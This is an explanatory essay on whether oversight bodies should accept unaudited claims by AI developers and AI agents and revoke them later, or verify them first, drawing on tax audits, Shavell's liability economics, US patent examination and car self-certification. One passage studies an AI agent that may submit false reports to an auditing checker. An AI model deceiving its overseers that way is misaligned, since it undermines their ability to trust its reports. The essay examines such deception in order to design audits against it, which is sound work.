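# Accept first and revoke later, or verify first: how oversight bodies can treat unaudited claims by AI developers and AI agents

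## Two ways to treat an unchecked claim, and what each costs

Regulators, patent offices, purchasing agencies and online platforms act every day on statements they have not checked. A carmaker declares that its new model meets the braking standard, and dealers start selling it. An AI developer publishes a report saying it tested its latest system for dangerous abilities and found the risk acceptable, and customers start using the system. An oversight body can act on the developer's statement now and deal with any falsehood later, or wait until someone has checked it.

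Economists worked out much of the logic of this choice in the 1970s and 1980s, in work on accidents and pollution. The choice is still open for AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Attestations and the two regimes

An attestation is a statement by a developer, a supplier or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) that something about itself or its product is true, offered for others to rely on. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, reserves the word for a statement issued after somebody has gathered evidence, reviewed it and decided that the product meets the requirement. It calls an attestation by the product's own maker a "declaration" and one by an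 independent third party a "certification". Most AI developers' safety statements are declarations at best, because an outsider often cannot tell how much review took place before the company signed.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An inspector with access to the records can verify the claim "we ran these tests and got these scores", but can at most find the claim "this model will be safe in use" plausible.

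An oversight body is whoever decides whether to act on an attestation. Under *presume-then-revoke*, the body accepts the attestation unchecked and withdraws acceptance if a later challenge succeeds. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally accepts income tax returns as filed and later audits a small share of them. Under *verify-before-grant*, the body gives no permission, right or access until someone has checked the attestation. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a restaurant that may not open until it has passed a safety inspection.

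Some proposals would require AI, like the restaurant, to be checked first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses "approval regulation", under which a developer would need government clearance before training one of the most capable models, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or letting customers connect to it. The paper's precedents are the US agencies that license aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to each action of an AI agent. Before an action goes ahead, separate authorities, such as a licensing body or a testing service, must each confirm one of its preconditions, and confirmations from earlier actions cannot be reused.

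### What presume-then-revoke needs in order to work

Accepting claims unchecked is only a regime, as opposed to plain credulity, if four things are in place:

- someone who can detect a false claim
- a forum that hears challenges
- a power to withdraw acceptance
- a penalty

The tax system has all four. Employers and banks send the IRS their own records of wages and interest, so a computer can spot many false returns by checking them against those records. Courts hear disputes. The IRS can disallow a deduction it had accepted and add a penalty to the tax owed.

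When oversight bodies accept claims about AI first and revoke them later, the weak point is often detection. Rivals, researchers, employees and inspectors could contest an accepted claim, but they need access to the facts and a reason to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reviews a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law. The proposal's originators argue that liability after the event will often fall short in high-stakes settings, because unlawful conduct is hard to detect there and legal immunities limit redress. They want a check before release in those settings, and think a mix of enforcement before and after release would probably work best.

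Disputes over safety claims need a forum that can decide who is right. Without one, a researcher who exposes a false claim gets only news coverage, which the developer can counter with a press release.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, withdrawal means that the body that issued a statement revokes it. The maker issues a self-declaration and has little reason to revoke it, so some other body must have the legal authority to stop the product or cancel the permission.

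If withdrawal is the only penalty, a liar ends up roughly where an honest applicant with nothing to claim would have been, but keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. Such an applicant therefore has nothing to lose by lying. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September 2026 accord of this kind between the US government and six companies. The accord is self-regulatory, so a company that breaks its word mainly risks its reputation.

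Even where all four are present, they take time. Much of the cost comparison depends on the *revocation lag*, which is the time from accepting a false attestation until its withdrawal takes effect, including detection, decision and enforcement.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose an oversight body receives many claims of the same kind, and a share p of them are false. If the body accepts them all, and each false claim causes harm H before the body revokes its acceptance, the average harm per claim is pH.

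If it checks them all, it pays V for each check. The check wrongly refuses a share f of the true claims, at a loss of B each time, which adds (1−p)fB. The check also catches only a share s of the false claims, and the rest slip through and cause the same harm as before, which adds (1−s)pH. Checking first is cheaper when these three costs together come to less than pH. Moving the last of them to the other side gives

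V + (1−p)fB < s·p·H

The left side is the price of checking, and the right side is the harm that checking prevents.

H needs unpacking, because some harm builds up steadily and some arrives all at once:

H = hT + (1−e^(−λT))L

Here h is the harm per month, T the revocation lag in months, λ the monthly chance of an irreversible loss, and L the size of that loss. If the risk is constant, 1−e^(−λT) is the probability that the loss occurs during the lag.

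The numbers in the following example are invented. They show how the comparison behaves, and no regulator should borrow them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of claims that are false | 5% |
| V | cost of checking one claim | $200,000 |
| f | share of true claims wrongly refused | 2% |
| B | loss per wrongful refusal | $5 million |
| s | share of false claims that checking catches | 80% |
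| h | harm per month from a false claim | $1 million |

Checking costs $200,000 plus 95% × 2% × $5 million, or $295,000 per claim. This cost stays the same as the harm changes.

| Case | H | Harm prevented, s·p·H | Cheaper regime | Checking pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of six months, no irreversible loss | $6 million | $240,000 | presume | 6.1% |
| Lag of six months, 1% monthly chance of losing $1 billion | $64.2 million | about $2.57 million | verify | 0.6% |
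| Lag of one day, same 1% chance | $0.37 million | about $15,000 | presume | 76% |

In the top row, the two regimes cost nearly the same, and a small change in almost any input would change which is cheaper. For example, verifying first would be cheaper if the lag were seven and a half months instead of six. Once the irreversible loss is added, checking now prevents losses worth almost nine times what it costs, and it would be worth the money even if only one claim in a hundred were false. Cutting the lag to one day makes accepting first cheaper again. With the irreversible loss included, the two regimes cost the same at a lag of about 20 days.

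Over lags this short, the chance of disaster is almost exactly λT, so each month that a false claim stands adds about λL, or $10 million, to the expected irreversible loss. That is ten times the visible monthly harm. It is also the hardest number in the comparison to estimate. An oversight body can estimate V from auditors' invoices and h from complaints, but λ and L for a new kind of AI system are guesses, and two reasonable people can differ on their product by a factor of a hundred.

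The one-day lag is also somewhat doubtful. It starts when the oversight body accepts the claim, so it must cover the time needed to notice the lie as well as the time needed to switch off the account. A platform may well be able to switch off an account within a day of learning that its owner lied. Noticing the lie that quickly is plausible for a false identity that a computer can compare with a register, but hardly plausible for a false account of tests that a company ran on its own premises.

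Where a false claim would do little harm and cannot lead to disaster, the formula favours trust, and some real institutions have chosen it. The National Academies' *Measuring and Managing Fare Evasion* describes how European transit agencies, short of staff and money in the 1960s, replaced conductors with a smaller force of inspectors who checked tickets at random, and made passengers responsible for holding a valid ticket. V was high because checking everyone required a conductor in every carriage, while H was only one lost fare per fare dodger.

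People also disagree about other parts of the formula when the claim concerns AI. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, quotes three advocacy groups who want companies to prove that their AI products are not harmful before selling them. It also records a worry that mandatory certification before release favours established companies over newcomers. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licensing for the most capable future models, while the commenter Engine warned of a "regulatory moat" around the large firms. If Engine is right, any calculation that counts only the refused applicant's loss makes B too small, because customers also lose the competitor who never applied.

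The value of s may also be too high. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated prior checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. A lower s weakens the case for checking first, and at s = 40% the harm prevented in every row of the table would halve. But accepting claims first would be no safer, because H would stay the same. Since prior checks would prevent less of that harm, the paper calls for better compensation and liability after harm occurs.

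The formula leaves out the time honest claimants lose while they wait for a check, which belongs in V. It also leaves out the money spent investigating and deciding challenges under presume-then-revoke, which belongs on the right-hand side. Finally, it assumes the decision cannot be postponed, so it omits the value of waiting for better information.

### The share of false claims depends on the regime

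The value of p depends on the oversight regime, because people decide whether to lie partly by looking at what happens to liars. The calculation so far has used a fixed p, but a p measured under one regime is a poor guide to p under another.

Tax figures give some idea of the size of the effect. The IRS projects that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time, and that enforcement and late payments raise this only to 86.9% for 2022. Compliance is higher where a third party also reports the income to the IRS, and higher still where an employer withholds the tax. *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, from the Washington budget research group CRFB, puts the net misreporting rate at 55% for income that nobody else reports, such as small-business earnings and rents. These figures don't isolate the effect of third-party reporting, because landlords and shopkeepers differ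 from salaried workers in other ways, and some of the gap is surely error rather than fraud. Still, the higher rate of misreporting where nobody else reports the income is unlikely to be a coincidence.

A penalty deters a lie only if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds what the liar gains. If a false safety statement is worth $2 million to a developer and the penalty is $10 million, the chance of detection must be above 20% to deter the lie.

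Random audits can provide that chance for much less than it costs to check every claim. In the top row of the table, with a six-month lag and no irreversible loss, accepting every claim costs $300,000 per claim in harm. Checking every claim costs $295,000, plus $60,000 in harm from the false claims that the check misses. If the oversight body instead accepts every claim and then audits slightly more than a quarter of them at random, and each audit catches a false claim 80% of the time, a liar's chance of detection is just over 20%. If that deters every liar, the harm disappears, and the remaining costs per claim are about $50,000 for audits and $25,000 for wrongful withdrawals. The total of about $75,000 is far less than the cost of either accepting every claim without audits or checking every claim.

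That result is too optimistic to rely on because it assumes that every false claim is a deliberate lie by someone who can pay the penalty. The assumption fails when the penalty exceeds the firm's wealth. It also fails for sincere mistakes, which have no G. A developer who believes that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because its own tests were poor, will make the same false statement whatever the fine. This may be the more common kind of false claim in AI safety, and the only remedies are better tests and checks by someone else.

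Deterrence also depends on whether a liar keeps the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models an AI agent that submits proposals to a checker, which audits some of them before accepting. A liar who fails the audit incurs the penalty and never receives the gain. If true and false reports take the same effort to write, deterring lies requires that the sum of the penalty and the gain, times the chance of detection, be at least as large as the gain. With the figures above, a chance of one in six is enough, instead of one in five. Under presume-then-revoke, a liar has often received part of the gain before anyone objects, so the stricter one-in-five condition applies unless the penalty also takes back the gain.

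Under a related rule, described in a FindLaw entry on law enforcement, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine should be $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm. For the middle row of the table, with H at $64.2 million and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would be about $320 million.

The audit rate can also vary between claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies an overseer who pays for each audit and sets a separate audit probability for each thing a claimant might report. In one version, the overseer commits to those probabilities in advance; in another, it commits to a rule that adjusts them to the mix of reports it receives. If every lie carries the same penalty, the deterrence condition suggests that the overseer should most often audit the claims that benefit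 the claimant most when believed.

For AI firms, the evidence on p is so far theoretical. In the economic model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), firms do more to reduce risk when they are more exposed to independent audits, and harm falls. The paper distinguishes documents that the company controls from evaluation that the regulator controls, and the gain comes from exposure to the independent evaluation. This agrees with the tax figures, where a second source of information accounts for much of the effect.

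### Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation

This way of reasoning comes largely from the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, who in 1984 published two papers on whether society should control dangerous activities by rules in advance or by lawsuits afterwards. (Shavell's later work also credits a 1977 article by Wittman.) The less mathematical of the two, which first circulated as a working paper by Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide the matter:

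- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the parties could pay for the harm they cause
- whether anyone would sue them
- what each system costs to run

Verify-before-grant and presume-then-revoke correspond closely, but not exactly, to regulation and liability. Regulation, in Shavell's sense, sets a standard that a party must meet before it may act, which is verify-before-grant. Liability applies only after harm occurs. Presume-then-revoke falls in between, because an oversight body can withdraw acceptance as soon as it learns that a claim is false, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Shavell's 2003 chapter allows for this middle case by distinguishing intervention before an act, after the act but before harm, and after harm.

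*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two methods mathematically and finds that neither is always better. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Low-risk parties then take too much care and high-risk parties too little. Under liability, each party adjusts its care to its own risk, but takes too little because it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm. Using both methods together usually works best.

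*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the working-paper version, gives an example of how the best mix of regulation and liability shifts. Each party could cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. With regulation alone, the best rule requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If liability is added, with a 90% chance of a lawsuit and parties who own $80,000, the best required minimum falls to $70, because fear of being sued leads most parties to spend more than that anyway. If the chance of a lawsuit is 65% and assets are $70,000, the minimum rises to $76. At 50% and $60,000, it is back at $86.12, and liability adds nothing. An oversight body can take this to mean that the less it can count on detection and payment later, the more checking it should demand in advance.

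Shavell's point about knowledge is harder to apply to AI. The developer usually knows far more about its model than any government does. In Shavell's analysis, this favours acting later, because an ignorant regulator sets bad rules. But that ignorance also makes false statements harder to detect, which favours acting earlier. Which effect is larger will depend on the claim.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) shows that enforcing a rule after harm occurs can cost less than inspecting beforehand, even when the regulator inspects at random. In its example, restaurants can install sprinklers for $2,000, which cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, so inspecting all of them costs $500 per restaurant. Inspecting a random 2% and fining offenders $100,000 is just enough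 to make owners comply, and costs an average of $10 per restaurant. Owners also comply if a court checks only after a fire and makes those without sprinklers pay for the damage, which costs an average of $5 per restaurant. The court has fewer cases as more owners comply, because there are fewer fires, while the regulator must keep inspecting however well owners behave.

For attestations, this favours investigating after something goes wrong. That conclusion depends on Shavell's stated assumptions that the court makes no mistakes, the owner can pay, and a check after a fire costs no more than a check before it. Shavell notes that an accident may destroy the evidence. When parties cannot pay, or nobody can show what caused the harm, Shavell again recommends using regulation alongside liability. A restaurant that passes inspection should then still be open to lawsuits, because an inspector who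 must visit every restaurant can check only a few things at each, while a court that sees only the restaurants that had fires can check many.

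## Patents: light examination, then challenge

Patent examiners and courts divide their work much as Shavell's restaurant inspectors and courts do. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. To qualify, the invention must be new and not obvious to people who work in the field. The applicant asserts that the invention meets these tests, and a US examiner spends about 18 hours checking. If the patent later goes to court, lawyers and technical experts may spend thousands of hours on the same question.

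Today's patent system mixes the two regimes: patents get a light check before they are granted and can be challenged afterwards. The United States previously granted patents for 43 years with no real check.

### Registration without examination, 1793 to 1836

Under Congress's first patent act, passed in 1790, three of George Washington's senior officials, including Thomas Jefferson, judged every petition themselves (Swanson 2020, *Making Patents*). At least two of them had to find the invention "sufficiently useful and important", and applicants they turned down could not appeal. In 1793 Congress replaced this review with registration. Anyone who filed the right papers and paid the fee could have a patent, and disputes over whether the invention was new went to the courts.

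This was a nearly pure form of presume-then-revoke. In April 1836 a Senate committee asked Congress to end it. Ruggles, writing for the committee in *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*, said that a considerable share of all patents were void. Swindlers copied machines on display in the Patent Office's model room, changed a detail and applied for a patent in the next room. Then they toured the country selling the rights, county by county, to buyers who could not detect the fraud. Others patented things that people had used for years and threatened to sue the users, who usually paid. The committee estimated that people spent several hundred thousand dollars a year on void patents.

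The committee was arguing for its own bill and did not explain how it reached that figure, but the mechanism is easy to believe. Courts could strike down a bad patent, but the system lacked challengers with enough at stake. For someone facing a small demand over a common machine, paying cost less than a lawsuit. The government's seal made matters worse by lending authority to a claim that no official had checked. Ruggles reported that even good patents had become nearly worthless to their owners, so honest inventors lost too.

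Congress responded in 1836 by giving the Patent Office examiners and the power to refuse.

### What a challenger has to prove

Examiners still start from a presumption in the applicant's favour. Wasserman (2019) told a Senate subcommittee in *Promoting the Useful Arts* that the law presumes an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot set out reasons for refusal must grant the patent. An examiner who runs out of time therefore ends up granting the patent.

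After the grant, a second presumption protects the owner. Under the Patent Act of 1952, a patent "shall be presumed valid", and a challenger must prove it invalid. The act does not specify how strong the proof must be. In most civil lawsuits, a party must show only that its claim is more likely true than not. In *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (Sotomayor, 2011), the Supreme Court held that a challenger needs "clear and convincing evidence", which means showing that invalidity is highly probable.

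The rule looks harsh on the facts of that case. Microsoft faced a $240 million judgment because versions of its Word program infringed a patent on editing documents. It argued that the patent was invalid because its owner, i4i, had sold a product called S4 more than a year before applying, and an inventor who waits that long after a sale loses the right to a patent. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Affirms Clear and Convincing Standard Patent Invalidity Proof*, nobody had shown S4 to the examiner. The usual reason for deferring to a patent office is that an expert has already looked at the question, but here no expert had looked at the evidence that mattered. The justices still voted eight to none to apply the high standard. They softened it by allowing a judge to tell the jury that evidence the examiner never considered can carry more weight, as Faegre Baker Daniels'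 *Supreme Court Decides Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* notes.

Since 2012 challengers have had an easier route, called *inter partes* review, in which administrative judges at the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board hear arguments from both sides and reconsider a granted patent. A challenger has to show a reasonable likelihood of success to get a hearing, and then needs to show only that the patent is more likely than not invalid. It may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications, so Microsoft could not have used this route for its argument about the S4 sales.

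### Lemley's case for light examination

An 18-hour examination lets many bad patents through. Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that society should mostly tolerate this, because very few patents ever matter to anyone but their owners.

Lemley estimated that at most about 2% of patents are ever litigated and that fewer than 0.2% go to trial. Perhaps 5% are either litigated or licensed for a fee, though Lemley was troubled that this figure was only an estimate. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. If examiners spent more hours on every patent, most of that time would go to patents that are never litigated or licensed for a fee.

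Courts that reached a final judgment on validity found the patent invalid 46% of the time. This rate can't be generalized to all patents, because most disputes settle before judgment, and the rest are presumably those in which both sides thought they could win.

Lemley then estimated the effect of giving examiners 36 hours instead of 18. He assumed that the cost of seeing an application through would rise by half, from $20,000 to $30,000 for a new one, because applicants would have more objections to answer and higher fees to pay. Allowing for some applicants who would give up, the extra cost came to $1.52 billion a year. Americans were spending about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on negotiating licences. If the longer examination stopped 10% of patents, and litigation and licensing fell in proportion, the saving would be $262 million a year.

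The result holds under quite large changes to the guesses. Even if the extra 18 hours removed 46% of the patents that people litigate or license, the saving would be $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. Lemley thought the money would do more good in court, where it could buy over a thousand more hours of work on each patent that people litigate.

### Frakes and Wasserman replace the guesses

Lemley had to guess how examiners would use more time, but Frakes and Wasserman (2019) found a way to measure the effect of time in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. When the office promotes examiners, it gives them less time per application. In artificial intelligence, for example, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest. The office assigns applications within each technical unit largely at random, so newly promoted examiners do not receive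 better ones. Any change in their decisions probably comes from having less time.

Frakes and Wasserman studied 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017 and found that examiners granted more patents as their time shrank. Applications handled by examiners at the highest grade ended up in lawsuits 78% more often than those handled at the lowest. The additional patents seem to have been weaker. When the applicant had also applied in Europe and Japan, the offices there, which spend more on each application, were less likely to agree with a hurried American examiner. Wasserman also reported no sign that extra time leads examiners to refuse more good applications.

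| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents issued | 10% (assumed) | 27% (estimated) |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% (estimated) |
| Applicants' legal bills | higher | lower, by $301 million a year |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Yearly saving | $262 million | $904 million |

The $904 million consists of $491 million from fewer lawsuits, $112 million from fewer challenges at the patent office, and the $301 million in legal bills.

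The new litigation figure alone would not have overturned Lemley's conclusion. A 44% cut in Lemley's total for lawsuits and licences would save about $1.15 billion, still less than $1.52 billion. The applicants' legal bills change the answer. Lemley thought a tougher examiner would make more work for lawyers. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time need about 0.56 fewer rounds of argument per application, and found little evidence that each round costs more. Without the $301 million saved on these bills, the savings come to $603 million, slightly less than the $660 million cost. Frakes and Wasserman state on one of their slides that they conservatively treat this saving as zero, but their total includes it.

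On legal costs alone, the case for longer examination is close. A reviewer on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell also questions whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality, and whether the effects seen around promotions would carry over if every examiner's time were doubled. But both calculations leave out the higher prices that customers pay while a bad patent stands and the inventions that it blocks. Counting these would favour longer examination, and they could easily outweigh the legal costs. Frakes and Wasserman are probably right that examiners should have more time, though the net benefit depends on effects that nobody has measured well.

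Lemley also assumes that examiners cannot tell which patents will matter, which looks wrong for medicines. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) finds that applicants behave as if they know which drug patents will end up in court. They pay for faster examination, file large families of related patents, and fight an examiner's objections instead of narrowing their claims. A patent office could use these signs to decide which applications to spend more time on. In a separate study, Frakes and Wasserman looked at secondary drug patents, which cover changes such as a new form or dose of a known medicine. They found that the benefits of closer scrutiny greatly outweighed the costs, partly because drug prices would fall.

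Giving examiners more time would not remove every bias towards granting patents. In 2016 the office spent about $4,200 examining an average application and charged a large company $1,600. It made up the difference mostly from fees that applicants pay only if they get a patent. Wasserman testified that when the office was short of money, it granted more patents to the kinds of applicant who bring in the most fees. Rejected applicants can also file again without limit, and the surest way for an examiner to stop a persistent applicant from refiling is to grant the patent.

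### Australia's patents that owners could not enforce

Australia tried an arrangement that seems to fit Lemley's argument well. Its patent office granted an "innovation patent", which lasted up to eight years, after checking only that the paperwork was in order. The owner could not sue anyone for infringement until an examiner had fully reviewed and certified the patent. Examiners therefore spent their time mainly on patents that somebody cared about.

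Two official reviews nevertheless recommended abolishing the innovation patent. IP Australia's *Phasing out of the innovation patent system* identifies them as a 2015 review by the government's advisory council on intellectual property and a 2016 report by the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. Much of the criticism was that the standard of inventiveness was low enough to let through patents of little value, and that there was little evidence the scheme helped the small firms it was meant for. Those problems could arise whether patents are examined before or after they are granted. Another complaint applies directly to unchecked claims. An uncertified patent could not yet be enforced, but it could still deter rivals, who could not tell whether it would survive examination and had to either design around it or pay for advice.

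The government accepted the recommendation and began the phase-out on 26 August 2021, after which inventors could no longer file new applications of this kind.

### The US challenge route in 2025 and 2026

Light examination is defensible only if challengers can get a hearing later. In the United States, the patent office's Director has the authority to decide which *inter partes* reviews, a type of challenge to granted patents, go ahead. For years, directors left that decision to judges on the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. In March 2025 the office split the decision into two stages. The Director could first reject a challenge for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a court already hearing the same dispute. The judges then considered the merits of the remaining challenges. In October 2025 the Director, John Squires, took over the second stage as well.

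*Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) reports that the patent office rejected about 60% of petitions at the first stage in June 2025 and 15% by September 2026. The memo attributes the drop to challengers adapting to the Director's stated policy. That may be true, but the rate would also drop if people who expected a refusal stopped filing, and in that case the route would be no more open than before. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the challenges that people decided not to bring.

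Squires said that taking control would make a Senate-confirmed official accountable for each decision and would stop the same judges from both deciding whether to open a case and trying it. Some critics had suspected judges of making work for themselves, which Squires calls unfounded. The memo, dated 10 November 2026, returned the merits decisions to panels of judges from 16 November. The Director still decides whether to open a review, and a new panel takes over once it begins.

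Senators had meanwhile become uneasy about examination. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* reports that a September 2026 hearing raised the question of whether the office had sacrificed quality to get through its backlog of applications. If it had, examination became weaker while challenges were still harder to bring than before 2025, a combination that Lemley's reasoning does not support.

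Patent owners have a legitimate complaint about repeated challenges, because they must win every one to keep the patent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each review has a 10% chance of wrongly cancelling a good patent. If the errors are independent, the patent has only a 59% chance of surviving five reviews. In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since later panels see much of the same evidence, but repeated reviews still increase the risk. An owner can also defeat a challenge in court, where the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence, and then lose to a different challenger at the patent office over the same publication, because the standard there is lower. Each defence costs money even when it succeeds. Someone deciding whether to build a factory around an invention needs the patent's validity to be settled at some point. Squires makes the related argument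 that Congress meant these reviews to replace litigation, not add to it.

The grievance is a reason to limit repeated challenges. An oversight body could refuse to hear the same evidence twice while staying open to anyone who brings something new. US law already does this in part. A challenger that takes a review to a final decision and loses cannot later use in court any ground that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in the review. The grievance is a weaker reason for turning away a first challenge before anyone has weighed its evidence, unless a court really is about to hear that challenge.

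### How far the comparison holds for AI

Patents are well suited to being accepted after a light check, but most of the reasons for this do not apply when an AI developer claims that its model is safe.

A bad patent mostly costs people money, through legal fees, licence payments and higher prices. A court can stop the payments, though it cannot always return those already made. Medicines are the main exception, because a patient who went without an expensive drug gets nothing back when a court strikes down the patent. Because most of the harm is financial, the system can tolerate a very long revocation lag. The discounting in Frakes and Wasserman's calculation implies that about five years pass before a typical lawsuit begins, and the few cases that reach trial take more than two years to do so. A seven-year lag would be too long for a false claim that a model cannot help someone build a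 weapon.

Patents also attract capable challengers. A company facing a $240 million judgment has a strong reason to search for evidence that the patent is invalid. Much of that evidence is public, because the patent and most of the earlier inventions that could defeat it are published, and a court can order the owner to hand over the rest. But the incentive is weaker than the size of the judgment suggests, because striking down a patent helps every competitor, so each may wait for another to pay for the fight. An owner can also end a case it might lose by offering the challenger a cheap licence. For AI safety claims, the developer usually keeps the crucial records on its own computers. A rival developer has the expertise to dispute the claims but no access to the records, and it may not want to invite the same questions about its own models.

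Lemley's main argument depends on there being hundreds of thousands of patent applications a year, of which only a few ever matter. It applies less well to the most capable AI models, because only a handful of companies train them and customers start to rely on each one as soon as it is released. Little of the effort spent checking claims about these models would be wasted. The argument applies better to the small claims that AI agents make in great quantities, provided that someone notices when one of them turns out to be important.

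The burden of proof is the part of patent law least suited to AI oversight. Courts demand strong evidence against a patent partly because an examiner has already reviewed it, and in the i4i case they extended that reasoning to facts the examiner never saw. An oversight body that accepts a safety statement without review has no earlier review to defer to. If it also required clear and convincing evidence before withdrawing its acceptance, developers would get the protection of an examined patent with only the scrutiny of the 1793 system, which granted patents without examination. The body should require challengers to meet no more than the ordinary standard of proof, more likely than not. Where only the developer holds the records, it would be fairer to make the developer prove the claim once somebody has raised a serious doubt.

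## Product self-certification: cars, efficiency labels and the EU AI Act

An American carmaker declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then start selling them. In the European Union, a carmaker needs a government's approval before it can sell a new model. Because the same companies sell similar cars in both places, the two systems allow a fairly direct comparison of presume-then-revoke with verify-before-grant. The EU's AI Act uses both methods, but for most of the systems it calls high-risk, it accepts the maker's own declaration that they comply.

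### US cars: certify, sell, then test

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US safety standards and enforces them, but it approves no vehicles. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), makers must certify their own vehicles and take "reasonable care" in doing so. The handbook and NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, which describes the work of the agency's testing office, give the following steps:

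1. The maker sends NHTSA its name and a description of its products within 30 days of starting production. A foreign maker must also appoint a US resident who can receive legal papers.
2. The maker attaches a label to each vehicle certifying that it complies. It also gives the vehicle a 17-character identification number, which no other vehicle may share for 60 years.
3. Each year NHTSA chooses some vehicles to test and buys them from ordinary dealers. Independent laboratories test them under contract, following published instructions.
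4. If a vehicle appears to fail, the maker may examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA's engineers then decide whether the evidence of a violation is strong.
5. If it is, NHTSA writes to the maker to indicate that it should recall the vehicles. If the maker does not, the agency can make an initial decision against it, hold a public hearing and then issue a final decision.

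Fines can reach $27,168 per violation. NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers, so a maker cannot give it a specially prepared one. A maker could still design all its cars around the published test instructions, but NHTSA warns that these may be less strict than the standard, so passing does not guarantee compliance.

The US road fatality rate has fallen by 80% over six decades. The Congressional Research Service (2020) partly credits the federal standards, along with new vehicle designs and greater automation. The decline suggests that self-certification has at least not been a disaster, though we can't tell from it whether approval before sale would have done better.

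However, detection is slow. General Motors began recalling 8.7 million vehicles in February 2014 because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was running, as Department of Transportation OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) recounts. NHTSA had first looked into airbags that failed to open in GM cars in 2007, according to Work Truck. That delay of about seven years is as long as a patent lawsuit, and lives were at stake. The switch was a safety defect rather than a false certificate, since a car can meet every standard and still be dangerous. But NHTSA uses recalls for both problems, so its slow response to a defect suggests it would also be slow to respond to a false certificate.

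Later audits also found problems. Inspectors sampled 35 of NHTSA's defect investigations over three years and found that 33 had missed the agency's own time targets, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes take too long*. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, also found that the testing office had no documented procedure for reviewing reports from its laboratories.

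A recall can leave defective cars on the road, because owners have to bring them in for repair. The Congressional Research Service (2021) gives a completion rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014. In 2020, five years after the government ordered one large airbag recall, nearly 16 million suspect airbags were still in cars.

The earlier formula for H, the harm from a false claim, stopped counting when the revocation took effect. For products already in people's hands it needs another term. If the maker repairs a share c of the units, and the rest stay in use for another R months, then, leaving out the chance of an irreversible loss,

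H = hT + (1−c)hR

In the first table's invented case, harm of $1 million a month over a six-month lag comes to $6 million. If 67% of units are then repaired and the rest stay in use for five more years, the unrepaired units add $19.8 million. Checking first was slightly more expensive than accepting the claim in the original case, but with this added harm it would prevent about $1 million of harm per claim at a cost of $295,000.

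### European type approval and the Volkswagen case

European governments check a car before its maker can sell it, in a procedure called type approval:

1. The maker applies to the approval authority of one EU country.
2. A testing organisation, called a technical service, tests an example of the new type.
3. The authority grants approval on the basis of those tests, as legalblog.ie's *Vehicle Components [EU]* describes. The maker must also show that its factory can keep building cars that match the approved type.
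4. The maker issues a certificate with each car stating that it matches the approved type.
5. Every other EU country must accept the approval, as Automotive World notes.

Even in Europe, governments check only a sample of cars and trust the maker about the rest, as NHTSA does. Unlike NHTSA, they test before sale and, until a few years ago, they let the maker supply the test car.

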